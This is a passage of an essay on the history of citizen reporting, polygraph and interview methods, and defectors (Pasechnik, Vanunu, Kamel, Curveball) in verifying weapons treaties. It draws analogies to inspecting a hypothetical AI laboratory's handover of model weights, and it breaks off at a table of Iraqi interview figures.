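In a passage that Rotblat quotes, Bohn also called for every participating government to make it a crime under its own law to violate the agreement or to withhold information about a violation from the control agency. Governments would have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation. He proposed telephone offices throughout each country so that people could report anonymously despite wiretapping.

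Portnoy doubted that a legal duty would make people speak. He thought that someone whose government orders silence while its published law requires disclosure would probably do nothing, especially if circumstances have changed and the violation seems justified. An interview makes doing nothing slightly harder, because the person has to give some answer. It is easy to say "I know of no such programme", but that would be a specific false statement that other evidence may later contradict, and a crime under Bohn's law.

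### Orlansky's assessment of the machine

The lie detector, or polygraph, records changes in breathing, circulation and the skin's electrical properties while an examiner asks questions. The examiner has to infer deception from a pattern of responses that recurs with one kind of question, but someone may also respond strongly because the question is embarrassing or the examiner is aggressive.

Orlansky worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon. He completed his report in July 1962, and the Defense Department declassified most of it in 1964. He visited the agencies that used polygraphs and asked for evidence that the machines worked. The Defense Department's agencies had carried out about 200,000 examinations in ten years, but he could not find statistically acceptable data on how often the examiners had been right. No one knew how much the polygraph added to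 an interrogation, either.

The examiners were still confident. In a survey published in 1953, 83 per cent of them rated the polygraph highly valid for recording physiological reactions, compared with 15 per cent of respondents outside the groups with direct experience of it. The agencies had not collected the information that would have shown examiners which of their verdicts were wrong, so the examiners had little reason to lose confidence.

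Despite this, Orlansky thought Bohn's proposal worth researching, and he had two good arguments for it. One was that people know things that leave almost no physical trace. A satellite cannot photograph a plan to break the treaty next year. Inspectors may also have no instrument that can detect a weapon nobody had imagined when the inspection system was designed, and a test may be too small or remote for their sensors. The people involved would know about the plan, the weapon or the test.

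His other argument was that an inspectorate could use a less accurate test than a court could. A court has to decide whether one person is guilty, so a mistake is very serious. Inspectors want leads, which become significant when several people react to the same question. A test that is mediocre for individuals can therefore be good for a group. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of people who know about a hidden workshop and 16 per cent of people who don't, and inspectors question ten employees of one plant. If none of them knows about the workshop, the chance that the test flags five or more is about 1.3 per cent. If all ten know, it is over 99 per cent.

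This works only if the errors are independent and many members of the group share the secret. Neither condition is likely in the cases that matter most. A badly worded question or a hostile examiner could unsettle all ten employees at once. Orlansky himself warned that an examiner's manner can easily affect the outcome even when the questions are completely standard. If only one of the ten knows, his reaction can't be distinguished from the false alarms.

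Orlansky also listed objections to using the method on Soviet officials:

- **Ignorance.** Leaders would not have to lie if their government arranged for them not to know about significant developments.
- **Culture.** Nobody knew whether the technique worked when examiner and subject came from different cultures.
- **Sincere loyalty.** Officials might show no sign of deception when they misled foreigners in what they believed to be their country's interest.
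- **Acceptance.** There was no evidence that the Soviet Union would find questioning any more acceptable than physical inspection.

Bohn's proposal partly answers the first objection because, as RAND notes, he intended to question people at various levels. A government can keep a minister ignorant of a secret programme, but not the engineers who run it. However, each engineer may know only a fragment of the programme, and engineers are harder to identify from outside.

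The third objection is harder to answer. The polygraph picks up the strain of lying, and an official who is proud of protecting a national secret may feel little strain. Orlansky found evidence that people could be trained to produce misleading records, and he rated Soviet scientists as at least equal to Americans in the relevant technology. An agreed list of key people would also show a cheating government whom to train.

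### What later research found

In 1965 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that there was no such thing as a "lie detector". The journal Polygraph reprinted this conclusion in 1976. The research Orlansky had asked for accumulated slowly. The most thorough review of it is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science.

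The council illustrated the problem of screening with an imaginary organisation of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90 per cent of the time. That index was slightly better than the typical laboratory result in the studies the council had reviewed. The examiners have to choose how suspicious a record must look before they fail someone.

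| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient, to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the strict threshold, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the lenient one, about one in 20 is, but most spies pass. Because spies are so rare, a moderately better test would not solve this problem. The council, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". FAS also notes that the polygraph failed to expose Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied against the United States for years.

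At Larkfield, the invented laboratory with 2,000 staff, three people might know about a secret copy of the weights. A test with the strict threshold would probably flag two or three of them, along with about 320 innocent colleagues. Orlansky's argument about groups would not help, because the three work in different departments and nobody around them knows about the copy.

William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar revisited the council's conclusions in a 2019 review of the main polygraph technique used in criminal investigations. They found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the conclusions still stood.

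The polygraph has better support as a test of whether someone knows about a specific incident. The psychologist David Lykken held that no set of bodily responses is unique to deception, but that a polygraph can sometimes reveal this "guilty knowledge", as FAS's *David Lykken and the Polygraph* explains. The examiner might read out five addresses, one of which is the site of a hidden data centre, and see whether the suspect responds more strongly to that one. This is of limited use for Bohn's knowledge detection, because the examiner normally has to know the right answer already, and Bohn wanted to discover violations that inspectors didn't know about. After inspectors had found a site, though, the test could help them establish who had known of it.

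*From Detection to Surveillance* (2015), a history of American lie detection, concludes that the polygraph was unreliable but useful to the CIA as a deterrent. Employees who believe the machine works may confess or behave better. This deterrent effect would be a weak basis for a treaty, because a government planning a violation could tell its people about the research showing that the polygraph is unreliable.

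In studies published up to 2025, AI has not provided a dependable replacement for the lie detector. Riccardo Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using large language models*, trained a language model on true and false written statements about opinions, memories and plans. It classified about four in five new statements of the same kinds correctly, but did no better than chance on a kind missing from its training. An inspectorate would face this problem because it would have no collection of known lies about hidden AI programmes to train on.

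David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had AI models judge whether people in recordings were lying. When the recordings were of interrogations, the models labelled most statements as lies, so they recognised about 86 per cent of the lies but only about 20 per cent of the true statements. With equal numbers of each, that is 53 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance.

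### Interviews without the machine

Most of Bohn's procedure does not need a lie detector. Without one, inspectors can still identify the people who would know, question a random sample of them and follow up suspicious answers with a visit. They lose a supposed way of telling whether one person is sincere, so they have to compare that person's answers with other evidence instead.

Ordinary interviews are unreliable too. Orlansky cited research in which different interviewers agreed 40 to 80 per cent of the time when reporting identical material. He recommended standard questions, tested beforehand to see how people understood them and whether their order affected the answers. Inspectors could then compare one person's answers with those of a whole group and check whether some interviewers got systematically different results from others.

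When interviewers reveal their evidence also matters. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic use of evidence during police interviews*, had police trainees question students, half of whom had committed a mock theft. All the trainees had the same evidence, but some had learned to hold it back and first ask questions that an innocent person could answer easily but a guilty one would want to avoid. Those trainees judged 85 per cent of the students correctly, while the others judged 56 per cent correctly. The guilty students were telling one small lie with little preparation, so trained officials would surely be harder to catch. But the method doesn't rely on nervousness, so it has a better chance of working on people who are proud of the secret.

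Inspectors at Larkfield could use this method to look for an undeclared data centre. They might already have an invoice for cooling equipment that matches neither declared site. Without revealing it, they would separately ask buyers, technicians and lawyers who approved the past year's purchases, where they were delivered, and which supplier caused trouble. Anyone who left out the cooling equipment would contradict the invoice. Larkfield's directors could prepare a false story, but they would have to coach everyone likely to be questioned, and each person they coached would learn that there was something to hide.

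Repeating the interviews makes a false story harder to maintain. Staff change jobs, fall out with their managers or forget what they said last time, and the 900 who moved to the custodian no longer depend on Larkfield for their pay. Honest witnesses' memories also change over time, so inspectors would have to treat a discrepancy as a reason to examine a lease or a delivery record, not as proof of lying.

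A secret copy of the weights gives inspectors much less to ask about. The three people who know about it can simply agree to say that nobody made a copy, and their colleagues can honestly say that they never saw one. The inspectors can check these answers only if they have a log that the conspirators failed to alter, or if one of the three cooperates with them.

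## Why treaties left citizen reporting out, 1962 to 2017

Bohn, Melman and Szilard had proposed several ways for governments to learn about violations from people, but none of the nuclear arms treaties that followed gave citizens a right or a duty to report them. Negotiators do not seem to have considered the idea. When Barry Portnoy reviewed the idea in 1971, he noted that a recent book on all the verification procedures disarmament negotiators had discussed since the Second World War contained no hint of it.

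### Satellites and the fear of spying

The early advocates had designed their schemes for general and complete disarmament. Rotblat thought interest in them lapsed when the Cold War intensified and that goal came to look unattainable. Governments turned to narrower agreements, such as limits on missile numbers, which they could now check without citizens' help. American reconnaissance satellites had been returning photographs since 1960. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says that enthusiasm for citizen reporting faded as satellites and similar tools emerged.

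A satellite can photograph a country without relying on the loyalty of anyone there. Its owner can also decide what to reveal, whereas an international office that received letters from citizens might learn something awkward about either side. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) mentions both the states' monopoly on the new technology and American concerns about spying. Those concerns were reasonable, because people could use a channel for reporting forbidden missiles to pass foreigners the plans of permitted ones. Both superpowers punished such disclosures severely.

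Khrushchev had publicly endorsed citizen reporting shortly before he discussed it with Szilard. In September 1960 a scientist asked him whether he would turn the whole population into an inspection force, and he replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. Nobody had given him a text to sign, so his reply didn't commit him to anything. Portnoy thought a formal proposal might be the only accurate way to gauge how governments would respond.

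Relying on satellites affected what governments could limit. Portnoy divided weapons development into research, testing, production and deployment. Instruments were good at detecting tests and deployed weapons, but inspectors could not search every building that might house a laboratory or a production line. People could report on research and production, which would also give other states more time to respond. They could also report on what weapons were capable of, as well as how many there were. A satellite photograph could not show whether a missile carried one warhead or several, so Portnoy suggested using citizen reports to help verify a ban on multiple warheads. The American-Soviet agreements of 1972 instead limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and did not restrict multiple warheads.

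### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy argued that citizen reporting would work only if four conditions held:

1. Enough people are willing to report.
2. They have a secure and readily available channel to the international authority.
3. A willing person is likely to learn of a violation and recognise it as one.
4. The authority can determine whether a report is true.

He considered willingness the hardest to establish. Apart from Evan's six-country poll, he had only a 1964 survey of Norwegians by the sociologist Johan Galtung. An overwhelming percentage of respondents favoured inspection by the people and said they would cooperate. But Norway had no nuclear weapons, so they could say yes without seriously imagining their own government as the violator.

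Portnoy thought people would be most willing to report violations if they saw the treaty as good for their country and themselves. He cited a study of arms agreements between the world wars, in which the treaties with the most elaborate inspection had the most violations. The study explained this by states' tendency to violate treaties imposed on them, such as Versailles, and mostly keep those they had negotiated. If AI laboratories are similar, staff may be less willing to report on a laboratory that was forced into a handover than on one that agreed to it.

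Galtung wanted scientists to design a free radio for every household so that citizens could send and receive messages on the authority's wavelength. A security service could have located anyone who transmitted. Portnoy thought the radio and most other suggestions intruded on sovereignty more than governments would probably accept, and he preferred Melman's test letters. He also pointed out that only communication from citizens to the authority had to be unrestricted, so each government could have a veto over what the authority told its people. That would make the scheme easier for governments to accept, but a government planning to cheat could block the announcements that explained what to look for.

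The number of citizens who would know of a violation depended on how many weapons the treaty allowed. If each superpower could keep more than 1,000 nuclear delivery systems on land and 500 under water, a violator would need a great many more to upset the balance, and many thousands of its citizens would know. A small group of scientists and politicians could evade a ban on all nuclear weapons with three or four warheads in suitcases. Citizen reporting therefore becomes less reliable as the permitted number approaches zero. The same would be true of limits on copies of model weights after a handover.

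### Screening false reports

Earlier advocates had seen that false reports could overwhelm the authority, but according to Portnoy none had attempted a solution. Some would come from well-meaning but mistaken people, and others might come from a government that wanted to exhaust the inspectors before it cheated. Even ambiguous reports could cause a series of international crises that destroyed the treaty.

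Portnoy took his solution from the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined individuals' complaints against their governments. It had received about 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected around 4,400 of them without asking the government concerned for comments. It rejected another 150 after hearing from the government. Many of the rest raised the same issue, so only about 18 cases went on to a court or a committee of ministers.

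His version for arms control had three steps. The authority would first forward each report to the accused state's main rival, which would check it against its own intelligence and decide whether to pursue it. If the concern was serious, the accused government could then explain itself, supply documents and, where necessary, allow a visit. A government that could not show it had complied, and refused to correct the violation, would face sanctions.

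The Commission's record shows that a small body can dismiss thousands of complaints with few resources, but not that an arms inspectorate would dismiss the right ones. Many human rights applications failed on legal grounds that an official could check from the file, such as the applicant not having tried the national courts first. Inspectors could not check a report that a factory is making missile parts this way. Suppose an inspectorate receives 1,000 reports, two of them true, and rejects 95 per cent. If it cannot tell true reports from false ones, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it rejects both true ones.

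Sending the reports to a rival causes further problems. The rival might drop reports about laboratories because its satellites could not confirm them, yet these were the reports Portnoy most wanted from citizens. Informants would know that their letters were going to their country's adversary, so reporting would be hard to present as patriotic. Portnoy worried that the rival might learn legitimate secrets, or insist on an inspection that the accused state would see as an excuse for espionage. He concluded that citizen reports should at first only supplement other methods.

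The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* suggests a more neutral model, the International Criminal Court. Anyone can send the court's prosecutor information about a crime. The prosecutor opens an investigation only if there is a reasonable basis for one, and gives the sender reasons for the decision. A separate unit protects witnesses. This model would keep the rival out of the first step, but an international office would still need intelligence from states to check many of the reports.

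### Rotblat's revival after the Cold War

Rotblat had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s he revived citizen reporting, under the name societal verification, for a treaty that would eliminate nuclear weapons. He thought a technical system that was 90 to 95 per cent effective was generally good enough for other weapons, but that a state which secretly kept a few nuclear weapons could blackmail the rest of the world, so citizens would have to help detect violations that the technical system missed.

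If instruments caught 95 per cent of violations, citizens would have to expose four out of five of the remainder to bring the total to 99 per cent. That would be difficult, because the violations that instruments missed would tend to be the smallest and best hidden, and known to the fewest people. Rotblat replied that even a concealed arsenal needs many specialists and complex facilities, and that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. His argument is more convincing for new production than for the hidden stockpiles that Melman's Team B had considered.

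Like Bohn, he wanted the treaty to require every member state to make reporting a duty under its own law, and also a right. He recognised that the law alone would not overcome the sense of disloyalty, and hoped that education would foster a wider "loyalty to mankind". The Panel on Fissile Materials doubted that this loyalty could develop in some countries and not others. It expected scientists elsewhere to refuse weapons work, and to report those who did it, only after scientists in the nuclear-armed states had stopped doing such work. Similarly, staff at an AI laboratory may feel little duty to report a hidden copy if competing laboratories have kept their models.

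Rotblat was less enthusiastic than Szilard about rewarding informants with money. He accepted that rewards might sometimes help, but thought people should report out of moral obligation and that payments could encourage false reports. To keep out hoaxes, he suggested disregarding all anonymous reports, investigating each informant's good faith before acting, and perhaps penalising deliberate falsehoods.

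These rules protect the inspectorate but put informants at risk. The Panel on Fissile Materials observed that many insiders will provide information only if they can hide their identity. An engineer who has seen one suspicious delivery may also stay silent if a mistake could look like a deliberate lie. As a compromise, informants could give their names to the inspectorate, which would keep them from the accused government, but informants would have to trust the inspectorate not to leak their names.

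### The register of scientists and Flerov's inference

Like Melman, Rotblat wanted to track specialists. Organisations of scientists would keep a register of specialists and note when any of them changed jobs, published on different subjects or stopped publishing. The organisations would also watch for unexplained university projects, unusually heavy recruitment of young scientists and large purchases of certain equipment. He thought scientists could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues.

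The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had already made this kind of inference. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

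Flerov was right, but he had several advantages. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, he knew who should have been writing about it, and they had all gone quiet at about the same time. But he could not learn from the silence where the Americans were working or how far they had got. Soviet agents in Britain had already supplied far more informative documents. Many physicists had also stopped publishing because they had moved to other war work, such as radar, so the absence of any one name proved little.

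A register that tracked individual specialists would have the same difficulty. Suppose it covers 10,000 specialists, of whom about 500 stop publishing each year because they retire, move into management or join a company. If a hidden programme recruited 30 of them, the change would not stand out from the normal yearly variation. If all 30 came from a subfield of 200 people, where only ten normally stop each year, the change would be obvious. A government that knew about the register could recruit more widely, or have its scientists save up finished papers and release them gradually.

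Rotblat's register also depended on open science. He expected the treaty to close or convert weapons laboratories such as Livermore in the United States, so that secrecy itself would be suspicious. A register of AI researchers would have to work in an industry where companies already keep much of their research secret.

### The clause that states did not adopt in 2017

Rotblat's proposal had its best chance in 2017, when about 130 states met at the United Nations to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. A UN working group had already listed citizen reporting as a possible verification measure. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) called for a "Rotblat clause" that would oblige citizens to report prohibited activities and protect those who did. They argued it would be especially useful for exposing secret research. A working paper dated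 22 June also presented the proposal to the conference.

States did not agree to citizen reporting. Al-Sayed and colleagues record this without giving a reason, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances. Time was one constraint. The arms control analyst Cindy Vestergaard points out that the negotiations took four weeks, compared with nearly 24 years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The working paper arrived about two weeks before the end, and it came from a university programme that had no vote.

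The more important obstacle was probably that the treaty postponed most of the difficult questions about verification. Mian and colleagues describe how states disagreed about whether it should cover the elimination of existing arsenals or leave this for later talks with the nuclear-armed states. *Fit for Purpose* (Patton, Philippe and Mian, 2019) explains that the final text leaves the job to a "competent international authority", which members have to designate later. Vestergaard notes that the treaty created no implementing body. People with a duty to report would therefore have had no obvious body to report to, and Portnoy's fourth condition would have been unmet from the start.

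The treaty also did not require every member to accept the strictest existing inspections, those under the Additional Protocol, which gives international nuclear inspectors wider access. NTI's *New Paper Calls on States that Sign the Nuclear Ban Treaty* reports that its adviser John Carlson complained about this. States that could not agree on these inspections were unlikely to agree to rewrite their secrecy laws.

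Governments may also have disliked the clause. The Panel on Fissile Materials observed that some states gladly pass on information about countries they consider rogues, but are much less keen to empower private informants who might expose their own activities. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, a debate among writers from developing countries, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan warned that officials there would probably think it illegitimate for citizens to monitor their state for an outside agency. She added that many people saw arms control as an instrument of Western domination, and that participants could be accused of disloyalty even if they broke no law. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim doubted that a legal duty like Rotblat's would overcome this cynicism. Neither was writing about the 2017 talks, and the states at those talks wanted a ban, so distrust of arms control probably mattered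 less than reluctance to authorize informants at home.

### From informants to satellite images

By then "societal verification" had come to mean something else to many specialists. NTI's 2014 report redefined it as states or international organisations using information that individuals and expert communities generate. The report explicitly excluded giving citizens the task of becoming "whistleblowers or amateur spies". The intended sources were commercial satellite images, social media posts and other public data, which governments could combine with their own intelligence before deciding whether a state had complied.

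This approach avoids most problems with loyalty, because an analyst in Washington can study a foreign site without betraying anyone. After Israel bombed a building in Syria in September 2007, analysts at a private institute located the site by comparing commercial images from before and after the raid. They showed that outsiders could pinpoint a suspected secret facility, but they already knew from the attack that there was something to find.

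Al-Sayed and colleagues note that most analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and concentrate on countries that their own leaders distrust. Rotblat had wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account. Al-Sayed and colleagues argue that without this purpose, the analysts' monitoring may increase distrust between states.

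## What defectors and interviewed scientists revealed about hidden weapons programmes

No treaty has set up the citizen reporting that Melman and Rotblat wanted, so it has not been tested directly. The closest evidence comes from people who exposed secret weapons programmes on their own initiative, and from inspectors who had a legal right to question scientists.

### Vladimir Pasechnik and the Soviet germ weapons

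The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons, but secretly went on developing them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes a complex of nearly 50 institutes and factories, plus five military sites, that operated for nearly two decades. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, told the US Congress in 1998 that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees. He also said that Biopreparat had over half of the programme's staff, which would put the total below roughly 64,000 (testimony published by the Federation of American Scientists).

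Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of developing biological weapons but had little proof, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate to look for it. The CIA blamed weapons research for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but the Kremlin denied it (The Spectator, 1993). In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France. He described a network of secret laboratories working on anthrax, plague and Ebola, according to Wright's (2001) obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*. The Federation of American Scientists says the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

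If each of Biopreparat's 32,000 employees had had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting the programme, there would have been a 96 per cent chance of at least one report. Yet it took about fifteen years for a senior insider to defect. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. The state also controlled foreign travel, and inside the country there was nobody safe to tell. As a result, very few people both understood the programme's purpose and could reach a foreign embassy.

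British intelligence debriefed Pasechnik for several years. His account convinced Britain and the United States, which confronted the Soviet leadership. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything. The strongest confirmation came in 1992, when Alibek, who had held a more senior position, defected to the United States and gave a separate account. Soviet documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that even after Pasechnik had talked, the leadership rebuffed Western protests and debated how to maintain the cover-up. Moscow acknowledged the programme only after Boris Yeltsin became president of Russia, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001).

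Pasechnik lived in Britain until he died in 2001, aged 64. Insiders who stayed in Russia were less safe. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in 1992 that Russia was developing a new family of nerve agents. According to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin then signed a secret decree that retroactively made these revelations a crime. The laws used against journalists in the Weimar Republic, by contrast, had been public. Prosecutors dropped the case against Mirzayanov in 1994.

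### Mordechai Vanunu and the bomb plant at Dimona

Israel had kept its nuclear weapons secret for about twenty years when Mordechai Vanunu exposed them in 1986. The weapons did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel never joined. Vanunu had been a technician at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in an underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. Britain's Sunday Times, which published his story, reported that only about 150 of the centre's 2,700 employees could enter this plant. The centre dismissed him in 1985, apparently because it suspected him of being pro-Palestinian, and he left Israel three months later with films and notes, according to the indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction*.

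Foreign governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu provided evidence of how many. Analysts concluded from his information that Israel had between 100 and 200, according to the Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004). The Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair* describes this as much higher than most earlier estimates.

Vanunu's account was unusually easy to check because he had taken 57 photographs inside the centre. The newspaper was still cautious. Its reporter Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that getting such a story wrong would have had severe consequences for him, the paper and its editor. Hounam flew to Australia to question Vanunu, and the paper then brought Vanunu to London for nearly three more weeks of questioning while it sought further verification.

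The delay exposed Vanunu to capture. Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* reports that he grew irritated with his minders and began walking alone. On one walk he met an agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, who posed as an American tourist called Cindy. On 30 September she flew with him to Rome, where Israeli agents abducted him. The article appeared five days later. An Israeli court convicted him of treason in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years, most of which he spent in total isolation, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Nuclear Leaker Vanunu Returns to Israel*. The authorities still restricted his movements after his release in 2004.

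An inspectorate would also need time to check what an informant told it, so it would have to protect informants as soon as they made contact, before it knew whether they were telling the truth.

### Hussein Kamel and the papers on the chicken farm

Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War is the case most like a handover. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to find out whether the government had kept anything back. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear matters.

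For about four years Iraq concealed that it had made biological weapons. The first breakthrough came in early 1995, when inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with trade records showing that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. On 8 August that year, Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He had been responsible for developing and making Iraq's banned weapons, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

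Within two weeks of Kamel's defection, and before they had interviewed him, inspectors had a collection of papers from a chicken farm. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* describes metal and wooden boxes holding over a million pages of documents, photographs and computer disks, which Iraq had always denied having. UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, believed that the defection had made the government give in. Once Kamel was abroad, Iraq had to assume that he would tell the inspectors everything, and it was better to appear to confess first. A senior insider's departure can therefore prompt disclosures before the insider has said anything.

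Iraq then admitted to having made 30,165 litres of biological agents and to having put some of them into 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Before the war, American intelligence had thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres. These figures come from the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction and which reported in 2005. Iraq's account of VX, a nerve agent, changed in the same way. It had declared only laboratory research in 1991, but in 1996, after UNSCOM had found evidence of much more, it declared 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). (UNMOVIC was the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.)

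The papers were also incomplete. An expert interviewed by PBS pointed out that the biological files covered research but contained nothing about putting germs into weapons. Iraq had given the inspectors so much material that they took a long time to find the gaps.

UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records an interview of about three hours that Kamel gave Ekeus and two colleagues in Amman on 22 August. He said he had ordered all chemical weapons destroyed and that no biological weapons or missiles remained. But he said Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds for making missiles, and microfiches of its nuclear designs, and had asked staff in the weapons industry to take documents home. He described two hidden missile launchers as a first step back to production. An AI laboratory that surrendered its computers but had its engineers keep the weights and training code at home would be in a similar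 position.

The note also records both weak and strong questioning. When Kamel said that there had been very few biological missile warheads, Ekeus asked, "25?" and Kamel said yes. His agreement proved little, because Ekeus had supplied the number. The IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero used a better test. He showed Kamel a letter supposedly sent to him by an Iraqi official, without mentioning that the agency thought it was a forgery. Kamel immediately called it false and pointed out mistakes. An informant who only wanted to please his questioners might have said it was real.

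Kamel was unreliable on some points. He denied that Iraq had ordered a crash programme in 1990 to build a bomb, although the Iraqi government had already admitted this to the IAEA. He also had reason to play down his own role, and insisted that he had taken no part in the regime's wrongdoing despite having run its weapons industry.

Inspectors could check his claims about what still existed much more easily than his claims about what was gone. They could search for papers and launchers, but Iraq had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without UN witnesses and had destroyed records too. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that this made a full accounting impossible. After the defection, inspectors trusted Iraq's statements even less and increasingly expected it to prove that nothing remained, which UNMOVIC calls "in many cases" a "mission impossible". A laboratory that deleted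 its spare copies of a model without witnesses would later have the same trouble proving they were gone.

Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone became public only in early 2003, when Newsweek reported it. Democracy Now! noted at the time that the CIA called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion that year, concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological stocks soon after the Gulf War, so Kamel had been broadly right on this point. He had gone back to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen acting for the regime killed him within days.

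### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

American intelligence analysts concluded from the events of 1995 that Iraq hid things well and that they tended to underestimate it. This made them receptive to an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball, and the National Security Archive (2007) identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims.

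None of it was true, but it became the main basis for the American judgement in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell used it at the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

The WMD Commission explains how this happened. The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, claiming that he refused to speak to them. The service that passed on his reports saw its job as relaying them and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts found his descriptions consistent and technically plausible, but a chemical engineer could have invented a laboratory that met both tests. Nobody on the American side had established that he had worked where he said he had.

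Curveball also appeared to have corroboration, because three other sources had each supplied one report of mobile facilities. The Defense Department's service had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts began to use it again two months later. Without it, only two reports supported Curveball's hundred, yet the October assessment attributed its conclusion to multiple sources. One of the two remaining sources recanted a year later.

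By 2001, satellite images had cast doubt on his account by showing a wall across the trailers' route at the site where he said they operated. Analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive them. With this reasoning, no image could have counted against him, because any evidence against the laboratories could be taken as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. In April 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. A CIA official who wanted him left out of the case noticed that he had been most helpful while he needed assistance with resettlement and became less so once he had the German equivalent of a green card.

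Five senior German intelligence officials told Drogin and Goetz, in interviews for the Los Angeles Times, that they had warned the Americans about the informant Curveball, and that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. The WMD Commission, however, reports that he claimed to have been at a production site when an accident killed 12 people in 1998. This disagreement over what he originally said shows the danger of using an informant one cannot question.

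Fairly ordinary checks eventually exposed him. After the invasion, analysts interviewed his former supervisors, friends and family and learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began there. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. Travel records showed that he had been abroad at the time of the accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Two months later the agency withdrew everything he had reported.

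The CIA thought that the Iraqi defector known as Curveball had lied to get permanent asylum. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had wanted to help bring down Saddam. Either motive would be a problem for the schemes of Szilard and of Clark and Sohn, which offered informants money or asylum. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by paying informants only after it had confirmed their information. It would still have to protect them at once, because genuine informants such as Vanunu need protection before then.

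### The right to interview Iraqi scientists

There were no inspectors in Iraq while Curveball's reports were circulating. They returned in November 2002 with the strongest interview powers any arms inspectorate had held. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441*, adopted that month, allowed UNMOVIC and the IAEA to interview anyone they chose, wherever they chose, without Iraqi officials present, and to take interviewees and their families out of the country.

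Inspectors first needed to know whom to interview, so UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the names of everyone who had worked on the banned programmes. In its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), UNMOVIC complained that Iraq's first list left out people Iraq had named in earlier declarations. The IAEA did better, obtaining a list of 430 key technical staff and their current workplaces. It thought the list covered most of the people who mattered.

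Getting people to speak privately was harder. The table gives UNMOVIC's running totals, taken from its joint press statement with the IAEA (2003), its February report, a speech by its head Hans Blix (reproduced on the website Al-Bab), and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

| Date in 2003 | Private interviews requested | Accepted or held |
|---|---|---|
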